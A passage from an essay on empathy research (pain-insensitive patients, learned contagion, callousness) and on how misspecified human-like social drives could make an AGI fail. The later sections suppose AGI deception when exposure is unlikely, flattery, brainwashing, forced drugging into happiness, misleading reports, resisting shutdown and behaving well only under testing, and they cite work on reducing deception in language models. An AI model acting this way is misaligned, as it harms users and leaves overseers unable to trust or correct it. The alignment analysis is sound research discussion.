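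Byrnes's circuit can explain this pattern, because it requires only a signal of displeasure. People who can't feel pain still feel fear, grief and disappointment, so they can recognize from a grimace that someone feels bad. But hitting their own thumb with a hammer has never hurt, so seeing someone else do it should mean little to them. Blair's proposed innate reaction to distressed faces would also explain why they had no trouble with faces, so the result doesn't confirm the circuit.

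In 2009 Danziger's team scanned 13 patients and a comparison group of 13 people. According to CNRS's *Can we share a pain we never felt?* (2009), the patients' anterior insula and mid-cingulate cortex responded normally to the sight of pain. The Psychologist reports that patients with higher empathy scores had more activity in midline areas involved in taking another person's perspective, but that the comparison group didn't show this pattern. Danziger's team suggested that the patients used imagination to make up for being unable to simulate the sensation.

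The patients' weaker emotional reactions to the videos are probably better evidence of what they felt than the normal response in the insula. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* mentions proposals that areas such as the insula respond to anything important, not to pain in particular, so a normal response there may not mean that the patients shared the pain.

Researchers have also temporarily dulled ordinary people's pain, with mixed results. Hypnosis reduced the brain's response to other people's pain. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, a placebo gel relieved pain in the right hands of 45 volunteers, but they felt no less empathy for people with injured right hands. We would expect the placebo result from Byrnes's circuit, since a predictor trained over a lifetime should keep working when one hand feels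 less pain. The effect of hypnosis is harder to explain, unless hypnosis also made people less attentive to what they saw.

### Heyes's learning account

Heyes thinks people learn to read minds from their culture, and in *Empathy Is Not in Our Genes* (2018) she argued that emotional contagion, such as becoming upset when someone cries, is also learned, through ordinary association. A miserable baby hears its own crying. Parents copy their baby's expressions, so the baby sees a smile while it feels happy. When thunder frightens a whole family, each of them sees frightened faces while afraid. After enough of these pairings, seeing or hearing an emotion in someone else brings back the feeling. Genes would not need to specify which expression goes with which feeling.

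An experiment that Russell Church reported in 1959 illustrates the idea. Rats pressed a lever for food less often while another rat was receiving shocks, and the effect was strongest in rats that had earlier received shocks at the same time as another rat.

*Maternal sensitivity to distress, attachment and the development of callous‐unemotional traits* (Wright, Hill and colleagues, 2018) starts from the similar idea that children whose parents respond sensitively to their distress may become better at responding to other people's. The finding that warm adoptive parents can offset an inherited risk of callousness also fits a learning account, but it fits the STAR model equally well.

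Callousness is substantially heritable, but this is a weaker objection to Heyes than it seems, because children could inherit differences in how strongly they feel emotions, how much they look at faces or how quickly they learn. Any of these would change what they learned about other people's emotions. The objection would be stronger if callousness were still heritable among children who were alike in all these respects.

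A better objection is that newborns often cry when they hear another baby cry, before they have had much time to learn. Heyes can answer that crying is an unpleasant noise, and that newborns have already heard plenty of their own. But in some experiments, newborns cried less at a recording of their own crying than at another baby's. If they had learned the reaction from their own crying, the recording of it should have upset them at least as much.

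Byrnes's work raises the separate question of why such associations would last. Suppose the sight of an injured hand makes you expect pain with a strength of 10, and the expectation loses a fifth of its strength each time somebody else is hurt and you aren't. After ten injuries it is down to about 1. The expectation doesn't fade this way in Byrnes's circuit, because the predictor learns only while you are attending to your own body, and the flag turns your attention away from your body just when the prediction would prove false. A defender of Heyes could answer that other people's distress often does mean trouble for you, which would keep renewing the association. That seems plausible for a family in danger, but less so for a stranger crying on television.

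Autism is also difficult to explain on Heyes's account. On that account, a child who looks less at faces should have fewer chances to link expressions with feelings, and so should be less moved by others. Many autistic people do have trouble reading expressions, but the autistic boys' concern for victims was normal.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

These accounts partly answer different questions, and more than one could be right. A child might inherit a circuit like Byrnes's, need the kind of experience Heyes describes to train it, and be at risk of callousness for the reasons Waller and Wagner give. The accounts still lead to different predictions in some cases.

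| Observation | STAR model | Byrnes | Heyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children with low fear or low affiliation, but not both | Few become callous | Depends on arousal and attention to people | Depends on what they experience |
| A drug briefly lowers an adult's arousal | No clear prediction | Sympathy, spite and the wish for approval all weaken | No reason for all three to weaken |
| Someone often sees others in pain but is never hurt | No clear prediction | The reaction lasts if they keep paying attention | The reaction fades |

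The drug's effect on spite would be the most informative part of the test. Many theories could explain why a drowsy person is less sympathetic, but Byrnes's is unusual in that pleasure at an enemy's misfortune depends on the same circuit as sympathy. The researchers would also need to check that the drug had not made food and music less enjoyable, since Byrnes thinks arousal may amplify all good and bad feelings.

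Nurses could provide the evidence for the last row. Many see pain every day without being hurt themselves, and some become less affected by seeing it. If they have only learned to direct their attention elsewhere, they should react strongly again when asked to concentrate on how a patient feels. If the association has faded, concentrating should strengthen their reaction much less.

Byrnes suggests testing this more directly in animals by finding the brainstem cells that detect a companion and tracing where their signals go. If the flag exists, some of the cells downstream should become active both when a mouse meets a companion and when something merely reminds it of one. Silencing those cells should abolish the mouse's reaction to a companion's pain but not to its own.

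## How a slightly wrong specification of social drives could fail in AI

Byrnes studies human social drives because he hopes programmers could build something like them into an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns as the brain does. His July 2026 essay, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, sets out his current thinking. Someone would still have to specify the drives exactly enough to build them, and a small mistake in the specification could matter a great deal.

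### The proposal

Byrnes imagines that a research group has worked out how the human cortex learns and has copied the method in software. The resulting AGI is very capable, but it pursues its reward with no concern for anyone, and it lies and cheats when that increases its reward. Other groups are at most a year or two behind. The programmers ask Byrnes what reward function to give the AGI.

He would start with an edited version of the human drives, giving the AGI Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. He would leave out the enjoyment of enemies' suffering and the wish to pick fights by keeping the friend-or-enemy setting always positive. The AGI could still stand up to a bully out of sympathy for the victim.

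The programmers would then have three jobs:

1. Give the AGI concepts of human emotions, labelled so that the rest of the code can read them. The AGI might form these concepts by watching videos of people, and the programmers would then find and label them.
2. Make the AGI use the concepts whenever it notices or thinks about a person. Detectors for faces and voices would direct its attention, and paying attention to people would be mildly rewarding.
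3. Connect the concepts to reward. Videos could train sympathy, but approval needs live conversation, in which a person reacts to what the AGI has done.

The first job alone may be too hard for now. Byrnes thinks it would benefit from a detailed model of human emotions, which nobody has, and he doesn't know whether the existing fragments are good enough.

All this concerns a hypothetical machine. Developers train today's large language models quite differently, and Byrnes doubts that such models will ever become generally intelligent. Many AI researchers disagree. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, a sympathetic account of his theory, accepts that if those researchers are right, his model of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

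### Changing one setting at a time

In the simplified version of Byrnes's circuit, the reward from someone else's feeling is a product of four terms: whether they register as a person, how they seem to feel, whether they count as a friend, and how much arousal they cause. Each example below changes one thing in an AGI that runs a hospital, using invented numbers.

**Strength.** Suppose the AGI could discharge a patient too early. This would gain it 6 points towards its other goals, but the distress caused should count as 10 points against it. The second column below shows what the AGI does as its sympathy gets weaker. The third column assumes many different shortcuts that all cause this much distress, with gains spread evenly between 0 and 10 points.

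| Strength of sympathy | Early discharge | Share of varied shortcuts it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 − 10 = −4, refuses | 0% |
| 0.8 | 6 − 8 = −2, refuses | 20% |
| 0.5 | 6 − 5 = 1, accepts | 50% |
| 0 | 6 − 0 = 6, accepts | 100% |

As the strength drops, the AGI's conduct gets worse gradually if its choices vary, and someone would probably notice. But if it faces the same choice every day, nothing changes until the strength falls below 0.6, and then it discharges every patient early. Even the intended strength of 1 is only safe for the temptations the programmers had in mind, and would fail if a new technology made some shortcut worth 50 points.

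Suppose a person-detector gives 0.4 for a face, 0.3 for a voice and 0.3 for human movement, and counts anything with a total above a cut-off as a person.

| | Score | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.8 | Cut-off 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient in the room | 1.0 | Person | Person | Person |
| Patient on silent video | 0.7 | Person | Ignored | Person |
| Motionless talking doll | 0.7 | Person | Ignored | Person |
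| Patient on the phone | 0.3 | Ignored | Ignored | Person |
| Recorded announcement | 0.3 | Ignored | Ignored | Person |
| Patient known only from records | 0 | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |

With a cut-off of 0.8, the AGI loses all sympathy for the patient on silent video, because a zero in the first term makes the whole product zero. Patients in the room get the same care as before, so a safety test using only them would not detect the problem. No cut-off can distinguish the patient on video from the doll, or the caller from the recording. A good detector would have to learn which thoughts go with real people, as Byrnes's circuit does. This learning could extend sympathy to patients known only from records, but the AGI might also learn the wrong associations.

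If the detector is too broad, the AGI will waste help on things that aren't people. With 100 hours to divide among 20 patients, it can give each patient five hours, but if it also counts 80 dolls, each patient gets only one. Byrnes thinks something like this happened when Blake Lemoine, then an engineer at Google, tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA. If a smiling doll counts as much as a smiling patient and is easier to produce, a powerful AGI could even make dolls instead of curing people, because it would get more reward that way.

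Reversing the sign of the friend-or-enemy setting could affect an AGI's conduct more than a larger error that leaves the sign unchanged. Suppose the setting slips from 0.1 to −0.1. A patient's distress of −10 then counts as a gain of 1 point instead of a loss of 1 point, a change of 2 points. Halving the setting for a close friend, from 1 to 0.5, would change the result by 5 points, from a loss of 10 to a loss of 5. The reversal could still do more harm, because an AGI with the wrong sign has a reason to look for people to hurt, while one with weak sympathy hurts people when they are in the way.

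Keeping the setting always positive would seem to prevent this. But Byrnes worries that an AGI without any spite might be unable to simulate the feelings of people who have it, which would interfere with how his circuit produces sympathy. He thinks it might need a little spite, perhaps only during training, which would require letting the setting go below zero.

**Looking away.** Suppose the AGI loses 10 points for watching a patient suffer, 4 for treating the patient and 1 for looking away. It will look away. Strengthening its sympathy doesn't help, because it might then lose 20 points for watching but would still lose only 1 for looking away. The programmers would have to increase the penalty for neglect, for example through the disapproval of others. If disapproval adds 2.9 points to the penalty for looking away, the AGI still ignores every patient, but if it adds 3.1, the AGI treats them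 all.

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes suggests that anxiety also makes suffering hard for people to ignore, and that love and a general interest in others may help keep their attention on it. He sees no need to give an AGI love, so whether it kept looking would depend heavily on the small reward for paying attention to people. The AGI might also persuade itself that a patient was fine, which would be especially hard to catch because its own reports would then describe a healthy patient.

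Most of these errors change behaviour only past a threshold, so good behaviour in tests doesn't show how close an AGI is to behaving badly. We would learn more by deliberately weakening each setting in a safe environment and finding where the behaviour changes.

### Too much sympathy

Even a sympathy drive that works as intended could be dangerous, because it rewards an AGI when people feel good, whether or not they agreed to what made them feel that way. A powerful AGI with only this drive might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Byrnes thinks sympathy also gives humans some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink, or to put the friend in an experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies pleasant experiences. He thinks people mostly don't act on this motive because Approval Reward makes them want to be the sort of person who respects others' wishes.

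Adding Approval Reward might only slow this down. Byrnes's essay presents the question as a debate between his pessimistic and optimistic sides. The pessimist imagines an AGI that wants everyone to be blissful and also respects social norms. It might gradually change the norms until people accepted the heroin. The optimist replies that an AGI that took pride in respecting people would see where its conduct was leading and object. A single AGI could plan ahead, unlike human culture, which drifts because nobody is in charge of it.

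The optimist also argues that since extremely strong sympathy leads to forced bliss and extremely weak sympathy does nothing, some range in between should do some good without overriding everything else. The pessimist more or less accepts this, but points out that nobody knows where the range is.

The range may also disappear as technology improves. Suppose a shortcut would gain the AGI 3 points and cause 10 points of distress. The AGI will refuse it only if the strength of its sympathy is above 0.3. Suppose also that forcing a drug on someone would raise their happiness from 5 to 10, and that overriding their wishes would reduce the AGI's pride by 4 points. The AGI will leave them alone only if the strength is below 0.8, so anything between 0.3 and 0.8 avoids both problems. If someone then invents a drug that raises happiness to 100, the strength has to be below about 0.04 to prevent forced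 drugging, and no setting avoids both problems. The optimist could answer that an AGI should feel much worse about drastic interference than about mild interference. That would help, but the programmers would have to make sure that it does.

### Flattery, secrecy and the circle of concern

Approval Reward has its own dangers. An AGI that wants people to be pleased with it now will flatter them, and one that wants them to be pleased eventually has a reason to brainwash them. It might even alter their brains so that they could admire it more. Pride in being helpful doesn't solve this, because most people don't think it's helpful to keep pressing a disagreement, even when the other person is badly wrong.

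Byrnes would rather the AGI took pride in finding out the truth and sharing it. He describes two ways people come to be proud of something. A man might become a proud wine expert because his friends admire wine experts, or because he loves wine and so comes to admire others who love it. Byrnes doubts that the first route would make an AGI honest, because seeming honest earns approval as reliably as being honest and is easier to learn. The second route might work if the AGI found confusion unpleasant from the start and came to be proud of clearing it up for others. This is his favourite plan, though he also says "I hate it and expect it to fail".

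People behave well partly because someone might find out if they didn't, and this motive may be a weak safeguard in an AGI. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. Suppose an AGI gains 2 points from a lie and loses 100 if the lie is exposed. It will lie whenever the chance of exposure is below 2%, which a very intelligent AGI could often arrange. If it instead loses 5 points of pride whenever it lies, whether or not anyone finds out, it has no incentive to tell that lie even in secret.

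Byrnes thinks his own honesty is mostly of the second kind. He worries about getting caught even when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie, but he is hardly bothered by annoying people with an opinion he is sure of. Some people also try to live up to the standards of a fictional character, whom they can't deceive or brainwash. The pessimist replies that people often go astray when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, since he led Singapore for about 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Byrnes concludes that some virtues can survive a large imbalance of power, but only if the AGI acquires them in the right way. His own introspection and the example of one politician are weak evidence for this conclusion.

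Byrnes also worries about which beings the AGI would care about. A detector's cut-off only sets the starting point, because people keep changing which beings they care about throughout life. Someone might start to care about bees after reading a blog post or because their friends do, and which beings people empathise with depends partly on what feels better. He leans towards making the AGI care specifically about people and letting it treat animals well because people want that. But he says people mostly want it "when it's costless", so this would do little for animals that are expensive to treat well.

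### The clinical conditions as templates

Each of these conditions suggests a way an AGI's social drives might go wrong. Other writers have published the comparison with psychopathy, and the remaining comparisons are illustrations.

| In people | In an AGI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what others feel without caring (psychopathy) | Accurate concepts of emotion, weak sympathy | Published |
| Approaching others without caution (S.M., Williams syndrome) | Liking for people, no alarm at threats | Illustration |
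| Missing social cues and so learning less from them (some callous children) | Detectors that rarely direct attention to people | Illustration |
| Losing kindness learned over decades (bvFTD) | A sympathy signal that fails after training | Illustration |

Byrnes calls an AGI without social drives a "ruthless sociopath". *Computational Dysfunction* (2026) compares today's language models to people with psychopathy, who often fail to take another person's perspective unless asked and are slow to learn what to avoid. In the studies of offenders, some responded almost normally to other people's pain when told to empathise, but not otherwise. An AGI might likewise answer well whenever a tester asked how a patient felt, but never consider the patient's feelings while working.

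An AGI that liked everyone and distrusted nobody would be easy to exploit. Byrnes points out that if you care about someone's feelings, they can manipulate you by displaying the right ones. A caller who sobbed convincingly might talk a hospital's AGI into handing over another patient's records. An explicit rule to check every caller's identity might make up for some of the missing caution, much as S.M. could recognise fear in faces once researchers told her to look at the eyes.

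Missed cues could do lasting harm if training has a fixed length. Suppose an AGI needs 1,000 examples to learn what distress looks like, and it encounters ten people in distress a day during 150 days of training. If it attends to 90% of them, it gets 1,350 examples. If it attends to 30%, it gets only 450, and repairing its detector afterwards would not supply the missing examples. Mark Dadds suggested something similar about callous children who rarely look at their parents' eyes.

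The comparison with bvFTD matters because Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to keep learning throughout its life. In his theory, a learned desire fades once it stops predicting reward. If a software update broke the connection between distress and reward, the AGI would stay kind for a while out of habit. If its concern for patients then faded by 1% a day, a test the next day would show 99% of it intact, but half would be gone in about ten weeks.

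Leaving the sympathy signal on is also risky. If programmers keep training the AGI's reactions on new judgements of what is good, the AGI may eventually find situations where those judgements no longer match what people meant. If the training stops, the reactions may lose their meaning as the world and the AGI's ideas change. Byrnes dislikes both options but leans towards continuing the training, which is roughly what happens in people throughout their lives.

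The comparison with bvFTD is the loosest of the four, because the disease destroys a lot of brain tissue and may remove knowledge of other people as well as the reward for caring about them.

### Other proposals

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), like Byrnes, want AI to have something like feelings. They argue that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising emotions and responding suitably, and that leaving out feeling encourages sociopathic behaviour. They want the AI itself to be vulnerable. Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, describes how one of them, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, would do this. The AI would treat certain internal variables as its health and try to keep them in balance. Harmful acts would upset the balance and good ones would restore it.

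Vulnerability alone can't be enough, because people with psychopathy can be hurt like anyone else and still don't care much when others are. The important part of Damasio's plan is the link between other people's welfare and the AI's own health, and programmers could get that link wrong in all the ways described above. An AI that valued its own health might also resist repair or shutdown. Crable warns that threatening an AI with shutdown could teach it to avoid detection.

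*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) tests a way to make language models less deceptive. The researchers gave a model pairs of prompts, one about the model itself and one about someone else, and measured how much its internal activity differed between the two. They then adjusted the model to reduce the difference. The idea is that a system that represents others much as it represents itself should be less likely to deceive them. The researchers retrained three models, five times each with different random starting points, and tested every version on 250 examples of a situation that invited deception. Deceptive answers became much less common.

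This is encouraging, but treating others like oneself is not the same as sympathy. If a model placed no value on its own welfare, treating others like itself would not lead it to value theirs. The overlap between self and other also shouldn't be complete, since a nurse who can't tell a patient's hunger from her own won't know which of them needs food. Byrnes's circuit deals with this by marking which feelings belong to someone else.

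*Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025), by Nell Watson and Ali Hessami, catalogues 32 AI dysfunctions in the style of a psychiatric manual. In "parasitic hyperempathy", an AI puts a user's comfort before accuracy, much like the flattery that worries Byrnes. Another entry describes an AI whose moral vigilance is so rigid that it can hardly function. Watson and Hessami stress that the names are analogies, not claims that machines have mental illnesses. The catalogue could help people describe failures consistently. But as the history of psychiatric diagnosis shows, problems with the same name can have different causes, so programmers can't use the catalogue to work out which setting to change.

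### Why an AGI could fail in ways no patient does

The harm that people with psychopathy do is probably a poor guide to how much an equally callous AGI could do. They live among people about as powerful as they are, need other people's cooperation, have to sleep, and may go to prison if they hurt someone. Most of the people around them also don't share their condition, whereas a thousand copies of a faulty AGI would all have the same fault.

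Human drives also develop in a human body, among other people and at human speed. Byrnes warns that the same drives might produce different behaviour in an AGI that developed under different conditions. A child who hits his sister sees her cry, but an AGI might change a million people's lives without seeing any of them react.

Most patients also keep their other drives. Someone with little sympathy still gets tired and hungry, and may love music or want to impress a friend. These drives limit how single-mindedly he can pursue anything, whereas an AGI might have only the few drives its programmers chose. This difference is one reason why forced bliss has no clinical counterpart. People with Williams syndrome can be extremely fond of others, but they don't try to drug everyone into happiness. Byrnes found this danger by thinking about what unlimited sympathy would reward, and studying patients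 would not have revealed it.

A more basic objection is that an AI's motives needn't resemble human ones. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that they only have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI meets. This standard is easier to satisfy, but programmers would need a good idea of what those situations will be. The essay also concedes that an AI with long-term goals might still find a harmful plan that its other values allow.

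Byrnes prefers human templates partly because experience with people helps designers foresee failures. That experience helps with problems like callousness and flattery, which people have dealt with for thousands of years, but it helps much less with an AGI that has few drives and enormous power. Byrnes also says it would be quite surprising if the best plan copied biology, and in a comment on *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* he says he hadn't meant to imply that Approval Reward is definitely a great plan for AGI.
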